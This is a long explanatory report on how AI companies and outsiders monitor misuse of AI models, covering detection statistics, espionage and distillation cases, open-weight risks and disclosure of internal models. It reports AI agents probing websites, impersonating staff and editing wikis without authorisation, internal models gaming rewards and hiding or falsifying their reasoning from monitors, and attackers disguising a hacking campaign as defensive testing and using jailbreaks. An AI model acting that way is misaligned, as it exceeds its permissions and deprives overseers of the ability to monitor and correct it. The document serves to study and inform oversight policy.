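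When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for risks it had not foreseen. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that anticipating every risk of the new ability would have been impossible. Based on Clio's results, the company changed its safety measures and acted against some accounts. Such monitoring could make up for a failure of prediction or testing if enough people misuse the ability in similar ways.

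Clio also showed where Anthropic's classifiers went wrong. They wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They flagged only 60% of a group of conversations about writing an uncensored novel full of extreme sex and violence, though Claude may have refused the requests they missed.

Clio's most serious limitation for catastrophic risk is that it finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The algorithm has to put every conversation in some group, so it might place one request about a nerve agent among thousands of questions about chemistry homework. Few users are likely to be planning mass murder, and their requests are likely to be unusual, so Anthropic has to rely on its classifiers to notice them.

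### What people use the models for

Anthropic has used the same approach for its *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations it sampled. In June, Anthropic (2026) began publishing results from continuous daily sampling. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

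OpenAI's June 2026 study found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. More than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English.

These findings support the guess that most AI use is ordinary, but they are weak evidence about misuse. OpenAI studied only individual plans and left out users under 18. It also left out banned users when it measured how habits changed over time. That is sensible for studying typical customers, but it removes the people a safety researcher would most want to know about. Anthropic's figures on API use cover only traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. Its survey of about 9,700 people excluded infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women.

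The growth of agents also makes misuse harder to detect, because a single instruction followed by hours of automated work contains fewer clues to the user's intent than a long conversation does. Half of the chats in which Claude writes a blog post or article take 13 or more rounds of conversation, while the typical session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contains a single human prompt. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

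### A thousand dangerous accounts among 100 million

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to dangerous people. If its detector catches 95% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 950 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 others.

The chance that a flagged account is dangerous comes from Bayes' rule:

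P(dangerous | flagged) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of accounts that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless accounts that it flags. In this example the answer is 0.94%, or about one in 106.

| Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
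| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

Monitoring is therefore harder when dangerous users are rarer. If only ten users were both able and willing to use a model to start an epidemic, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 flags to find one of them.

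Monitoring can still be useful if people review the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, reviewing 101,000 flags would take eight or nine people a year, which a large AI company can afford. If those reviewers recognised 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly kept 1% of the harmless ones, 855 dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones would remain, so nearly half of the remaining accounts would be dangerous. Real detectors also usually give a score, so reviewers can start with the highest-scoring cases.

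However, the reviewers read much the same text as the software, so a user who hides their purpose well may get past both. The company can count false alarms by reviewing its flags, but without a complete list of dangerous users, it cannot tell whether the detector catches 95% of them or 50%. Testers can pose as criminals to estimate this share, but the estimate will be too high if real criminals are more careful.

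### What monitoring has caught, and how late

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The company published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The hackers had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. They told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Over about ten days the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified organisations that the hackers had attacked.

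Monitoring helped end the campaign and led to warnings for the victims, but it came too late to prevent the first break-ins. For espionage that is a partial success, because ending a campaign early limits how much is stolen. The same delay would be much worse if the first successful misuse killed people.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities on a far larger scale through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, other technical data and, in MiniMax's case, timing that matched the company's public plans for new products.

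Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, but makes no such claim about the other two. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while monitoring the campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has reasons to stress the threat, because these companies are competitors and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But even by Anthropic's own account, one customer had made millions of requests under false names. Detecting a customer that large is poor evidence that Anthropic could find a careful individual who makes fifty requests.

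AI companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to rivals using false accounts to distill Claude. It said that the campaigns were becoming more intense and sophisticated and that no company could solve the problem alone, so closing accounts had evidently not been enough.

Influence campaigns, which use false identities or hidden sponsors to sway public opinion, are easier to recognise because the operators often ask for help with the deception itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI learned far more from these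 than from the refused request, because they revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

All of these accounts come from companies describing their own successes. They show that monitoring can catch professional groups, including ones that work for governments, but not what share of such groups it catches, because nobody can count the groups it misses.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed reports that the company had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months before the attack without telling the police. According to O'Leary (2026), automated software detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then banned it but did not find the "credible and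 imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it contacted police.

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who return, but it missed this account, and the company found it only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and time. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred her first account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised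 to the town.

OpenAI's reasons for its decision are disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints from people who were at the school. The complaints, which no court has tested, allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said that the executive blamed in the complaints took no part in the decision.

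On December 7, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's argument that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn someone whom a patient threatens. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI's case that the chatbot did not assist her, but they also suggest that reviewers had many chances to notice her.

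OpenAI detected her first account through its software and reviewers, so better detection in June 2025 would have changed little. The company failed at the next two steps, deciding what to do and keeping her from coming back. Calling the police might not have prevented the attack. They would have had eight months to act, but perhaps no evidence beyond a record of disturbing conversations.

A lower threshold for calling the police would lead to more reports of harmless people. In the base-rate example, a company that reported every flagged account would report about 105 harmless people for every dangerous one. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone after an officer came to the door. Reports made after human review would be far more accurate, which is a good reason to set the threshold after review. The question of who should set it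 remains. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from the product.

Governments had trouble getting the facts even after the attack. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In December a California judge ordered their release (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

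### Identity checks and restricted release

A company that checks identity documents can ban a person instead of an email address. The Tumbler Ridge attacker would have needed someone else's documents to open a second account, and a network of 20,000 false accounts would have needed 20,000 identities. Criminals can buy stolen identities and a government can manufacture them, so checks mainly make misuse harder and more expensive. They are most useful against impulsive individuals and large-scale copying, and least useful against a well-funded group that needs only a few accounts.

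Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these account types most often. The tighter checks burden students, independent researchers and small firms, who may have the least paperwork to show. Checks on account holders also do not identify the people who use a chatbot that another firm has built on the model.

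Restricted release lets a company see more, because it chooses its customers before giving them the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme, and still does with Claude Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable. With hundreds or thousands of customers instead of millions, staff can find out who each one is and why it wants the model, and can call the customer when they see something odd.

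But malicious hacking may become harder to detect, because a request to build a working exploit, which stands out on a general service, is normal work at a security company. A detector that looks for hacking will therefore flag honest employees along with dishonest ones. The AI company then depends on its customers to watch their own staff and protect their passwords. Approved organisations are also attractive targets for thieves, since their accounts give access to a model that others cannot get.

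Excluding whole groups of people is even cruder. Anthropic's rule on China keeps ordinary businesses there from using Claude, yet three AI companies got millions of answers from it through resellers. Such a rule mostly stops people who are willing to obey it. It may still be worthwhile if it makes large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but the published figures do not show by how much.

Every check also adds to what a company knows about people who have done nothing wrong. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a verified name makes those conversations far more damaging if they leak. Courts can also demand these conversations. In a copyright case that newspapers brought against OpenAI, the company resisted an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots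 on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much or keep it longer than necessary.

Deleting conversations sooner would better protect users from data theft, legal demands and snooping employees. It would also make slow or scattered misuse harder to find, because investigators often recognise a pattern only when they compare new requests with old ones. A company could keep flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest quickly, which would still protect most users. But it would then lose early evidence of any misuse that its software could not yet flag, including misuse of an ability that the company did not know its model had.

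## Which uses can no company see?

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the model's maker never has a record of the conversation to keep or delete. This matters more as such models become more capable. In hacking, the best of them are about half a year behind the leading closed models, whose weights stay private. AI agents leave traces on the websites they visit, but a site's owner often cannot tell who sent the agent.

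### What a developer gives up with the weights

People who download an open-weight model can use it without contacting its developer again, so the developer can't scan their requests or ban their accounts. A company can shut down a closed model that runs on its own servers, but people can keep sharing copies of an open-weight model even after the company deletes the download page.

Most safeguards are also lost when someone downloads a model's weights. The filters that check requests are separate software, and a downloaded copy may run without them. The model's training to refuse harmful requests comes with the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible".

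Many people who use an open-weight model don't run it themselves. The strongest ones are too large for an ordinary laptop, so users often send requests to the developer's service or to a hosting company, and either can keep records and ban customers. But someone who wants to hide their use can choose a host that keeps no records, or rent chips and run the model privately, which makes hiding much easier than it is with a closed model.

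GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how little protection may remain when people run their own copy of a model. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if somebody runs them, so a private copy has only the trained refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and restricts its own strongest models, so the comparison serves their employer's interests. Still, AISI had found the same weakness in earlier open-weight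 models, whose safeguards barely hindered its tests.

Users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks". These are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies can fix those models for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can only publish a better version of GLM-5.3 and hope people switch to it.

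### How far open-weight models trail

AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched a model from November 2025. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February.

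AISI warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly did so in August, scoring 160 on the hacking version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best closed models had reached 171 by October, but warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests. These scores imply the lag stated in the title of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

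Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than AISI partly because the two measure it differently. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counts back from October. GLM-5.3 came out four or five months after the closed models it most resembles, which is within AISI's range.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The lag also gives companies a chance to discover abilities they missed in testing. If customers start misusing a closed model in an unexpected way, its developer may notice while the best open-weight models are still too weak to be misused that way. A few months may be enough to fix a web browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals and water plants.

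Price matters as well as skill. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. The extra attempts help if the weaker model succeeds occasionally, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, which reduces it to roughly a thirteenth each year.

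### GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

An experiment Epoch AI published on October 30 gives a clearer idea of what a model at this level can do. Developers of open-source software often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. Exploiting the patch gap used to require a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

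*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the work alone. The model worked offline against the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, with up to 48 hours for each and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, in one case after 12 hours, by producing a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

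The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox research project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need everything they built, so a first attack would probably cost between $1,000 and $100,000. Later attacks would be much cheaper, and their cost is the one that matters if many people are attacking many programs.

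The six successes in six attempts also don't show that GLM-5.3 can break any program. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on an unpublished flaw as well as the one revealed by the fix. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the version released on October 27, and they expect this to make similar attacks harder. They also spent around $100,000 trying to break Google Chrome in the same way and failed, though they point out that a better prompt or a stronger model might succeed. For now, the experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can break one major browser under favourable conditions.

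The researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and none of the hosts' safeguards intervened. They had described the task as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker's actions would have looked the same. The hosts were in a position to see this misuse but were unable or unwilling to recognise it. If hosts recognised misuse more often, careful attackers could run the model on private machines instead, but careless ones might not.

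Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Both changes would help against any attacker, whichever model the attacker uses and whether or not anyone is monitoring that use. Firefox and Chrome already update every week.

### What a developer can do before release

A developer can let defenders try a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or alteration. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, so this ability did not surprise the company. Two weeks is enough for two weekly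 browser updates, but phone operating systems also have patch gaps, as does the software inside routers, which many owners rarely update.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of what would have been a gain of 57.5 percentage points. Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox.

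Filtering seems to work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they still lacked the removed knowledge after far more hostile retraining than ordinary safeguards could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

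Hacking ability is probably harder to remove because it overlaps so much with programming. A model that can trace how a program handles its input can also find the input that breaks it, and no developer wants to sell a coding assistant without that skill. Knowledge about particular pathogens is more separate from what most customers need. Even with pathogens, a developer has to choose what to filter out before training the model, so filtering can't remove an ability that nobody has thought of. Filtering also makes the model less useful to people who defend against the same threat.

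### Whose agent is it?

In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events involving the company Trajectory Labs, during an outside evaluation of how well AI models follow people's intentions. The agents reached no private data. Epoch AI could name a company involved, which victims often cannot do.

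*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports traces of apparent AI agents that used aggressive methods to get public data from government sites, including failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education database and Library and Archives Canada. The evidence came from a public website scanner and a Portuguese web archive, which the agents had used to send requests. When a request comes through an archive, the government server receives the archive's address, so the server's records may not reveal who runs the agent. Cable and colleagues found no case where agents obtained non-public information.

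Transluce, the research organisation that published that study, also keeps a list of agent activity that people have noticed online, called *Incident Investigations*. One entry describes what may be agents searching old newspapers in five archives, and Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown. The search was presumably harmless, but an observer who can't tell who sent an agent can't ask the operator to explain its purpose or stop it.

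Some victims find out only if they investigate. Willison (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as confirming that it searched for and found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits to its wikis. Wikimedia already knew which company's activity to look for and had skilled staff to do the search, but the owner of a small online shop would have neither advantage.

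The number of agents could become very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions for the most capable models and about 1.9 billion for a cheap open-weight model. Li and Bye say it is uncertain whether demand will grow fast enough to fill this capacity. If 100 million agents were running and one in a million misbehaved each day, there would be 100 incidents a day.

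Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed remedies in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), before most of these agents existed. One is an agent identifier, which shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent and perhaps who is responsible for it. Another is an activity log, in which the company running the agent records the agent's inputs and actions so that investigators can later reconstruct an incident. They also considered monitoring agents in real time, which could stop harm in progress but is more intrusive.

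Later papers worked out the details. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggested giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and linking it to information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending the protocols people already use to log in to websites, so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

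Identifiers would have helped in several of the 2026 cases, because the agents belonged to companies that weren't trying to hide. A website owner could have contacted the company the same day. But the identifier would have to come from the company's systems rather than the model, since an agent that impersonates Epoch AI's staff could also lie about its identity. A cryptographic signature would let the website check that the identifier was real.

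Criminals would leave identifiers off their agents. A website could refuse agents without one, but it would first have to distinguish them from people, and agents are getting better at passing for people. Identifiers are therefore most useful for accidents, where the person responsible has no reason to hide. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledged that their measures are harder to apply to agents that users run themselves. They also warned about privacy and the concentration of power. A log of everything someone's agent does is a detailed record of that person's life, and large companies could use identification rules to shut out smaller competitors.

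### What computing providers can see

Someone who runs a large open-weight model without using the developer's service still needs chips, and usually rents them. The provider knows how many chips the customer used, what kind they were, how long they ran and how the customer paid. It normally does not know what the customer used them for. Many customers encrypt their data or have contracts that forbid the provider to inspect it, and a customer such as a bank would be unlikely to rent computers without these protections.

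Egan and Heim suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that these providers check their customers as banks do. A provider would verify who its largest customers are, keep records and report suspicious cases. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can also estimate how much computing a job used, and whether it was training a large model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's data. They said providers already have most of the information they would need.

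Such checks are much better at finding someone who trains a frontier model than someone who misuses one. Training on 50,000 chips for 90 days takes 108 million chip-hours, and no provider could overlook a customer that size. One of the Firefox attacks cost $1,000. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that buys about 333 chip-hours, or eight chips for less than two days. A small company running a customer-service chatbot might use more. If providers had to investigate every customer of that size, they would face many false alarms, as AI companies do, and have less information to sort them.

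A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also concerns large users. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using data centres in other countries to use Nvidia chips without importing them. A data centre has to find out who its big customers are to know whether it needs a licence, so the rule should make it easier to see who develops AI, though it will reveal little about individual misuse.

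The rule could still affect misuse indirectly, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Slower releases would give defenders longer to prepare. The forecast comes from people close to a company that would benefit from looser rules.

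Enforcement will be imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips, though not proof of it. Checks by American providers alone would still cover most of the world's supply, because about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. However, an attacker who needs only eight chips can seek them from other providers.

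### The case for open weights

Researchers need a model's weights to see how an ability arises inside it or to test what further training could bring out, and open weights give people outside the company that access. AISI says that some of its own safety research depends on it. The experiments on random seeds and attention patterns in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models would have been impossible with a closed model. Releasing weights therefore helps researchers understand models, even though it leaves companies less able to see how people use them.

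Open-weight models also offer privacy. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no court can order an AI company to hand over conversations it never received. AISI also notes that a developer cannot change or withdraw a model that users have downloaded, which is useful for a business that depends on it. The same facts make misuse hard to stop, and no technical change would give the hospital this protection while denying it to a criminal.

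Defenders can use the models too. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools instead of relying on a few companies with closed models. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic and OpenAI have given their strongest hacking models first to selected organisations. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions, though a critic in the same article called this overstated. One case cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more, and Ament and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion on this from their own experiment.

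Open weights also limit the power of the largest companies. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $105 billion, roughly ten times that of six leading Chinese AI companies combined. If nobody could download a good model, a few American companies would decide who may use advanced AI and on what terms. Many people outside the United States see that as a danger in itself, and it would conflict with the purpose of a policy meant to make AI more accountable.

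Defenders of open release add that critics often count harms that were already possible without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already possible with search engines, existing software and closed models. For example, a model's ability to explain something that is in every textbook adds almost no risk. They recommended specifying the threat, examining existing defences and then looking for evidence of added risk. They found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

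The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has provided some of the evidence they asked for. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes its account of recent attacks in which criminals used agents to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' systems. The criminals could attack more quickly and persistently than before, though none of the weaknesses was new and the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. They kept costs low by using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

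If attacks have been limited mainly by the number of skilled attackers and the hours they can work, the marginal risk could be large even though a skilled attacker could have done the same things before. The Firefox experiment supports this. Patch-gap attacks were possible without GLM-5.3, but few people could carry them out, and now the main requirement may be $1,000 and some preparation.

The argument also depends on what one compares a new model with. If each open-weight release is only slightly better than the last, its marginal risk will always look small, even if the risks of ten such releases add up to a large one. It is fairer to compare a series of releases with a world in which developers had stopped publishing weights at some earlier level of capability. That comparison should also count criminals' existing access to closed models through resellers and false accounts, which reduces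 the added risk of an open model. Some added risk remains because a company can close a false account when it discovers one.

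## What can governments and the public learn about models inside the companies?

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself can use it for months before outsiders learn it exists. They then learn about it mostly from documents the company chose to publish. Laws in California and the European Union now require some reporting, but most of it concerns models on sale or incidents that have already caused serious harm.

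### Why outsiders find out late

A company can start using a model internally as soon as it is useful. Engineers have it write code, run experiments and produce training data for other models. Selling it takes longer, because the company has to build safeguards, finish its tests and find enough chips to serve customers. Most public documents about a model appear when it goes on sale, so a model that is never sold may have none.

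Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on August 14 that Anthropic staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. The information came from a company report describing the situation on July 15, so it was already a month old.

Outsiders sometimes learn that an internal model exists because of something it has done. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented in November, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Such events reveal one striking ability but little about what else the model can do.

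Delaying a release for safety makes this period longer. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay was sensible because it kept the model away from criminals, but it also prevented academics, customers and security researchers from finding problems OpenAI might have missed.

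### What staff told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described them to Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

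Part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, because a more capable model finds more ways to earn high scores by cheating. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning models write before they act, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. If the sources are right, the companies are losing the ability to monitor some of what their own models do.

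OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

The account is hard to weigh because "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and no outsider can examine the models. But some insiders have said similar things under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Fortune (2026), in an article on an Anthropic researcher's resignation, quoted another critic, Marks, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

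Staff at both companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills notes that a company could still sell products built on such a model in fields like science and mathematics. But outsiders could no longer query the model directly, so they would depend even more on what the company told them.

### System cards and risk reports

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. For example, Anthropic said in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that these models had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released. A system card covers a single release, but Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its models together, including some it has not released.

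Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* for August 2026 covers models that act against people's intentions, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The limitations it lists include the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may be better at concealing their actions than the company believes.

The report also gave outsiders their first figures for Model 2. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a test of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. But on the company's capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. A reader who saw only the index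 would have thought the model was a small improvement, although it was much better at the work Anthropic was using it for.

Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use accidentally switched off the filters against biological weapons for about 50,000 outside contractors. They exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody noticed for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the lapse the most serious thing in the report. The incident is good evidence that a company can fail to see how people it has hired use systems it controls.

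吕 suggests that Anthropic was this open in order to impress investors. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors could read a report about a powerful and slightly alarming model as a sign that it was still ahead. That may have been one motive, but a company that wanted only to impress investors would probably not have mentioned the contractors.

A bigger weakness is that the company decides what the public version contains. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The difference matters because a doubling was one of the warning levels in Anthropic's safety policy.

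### Checking the company's reasoning

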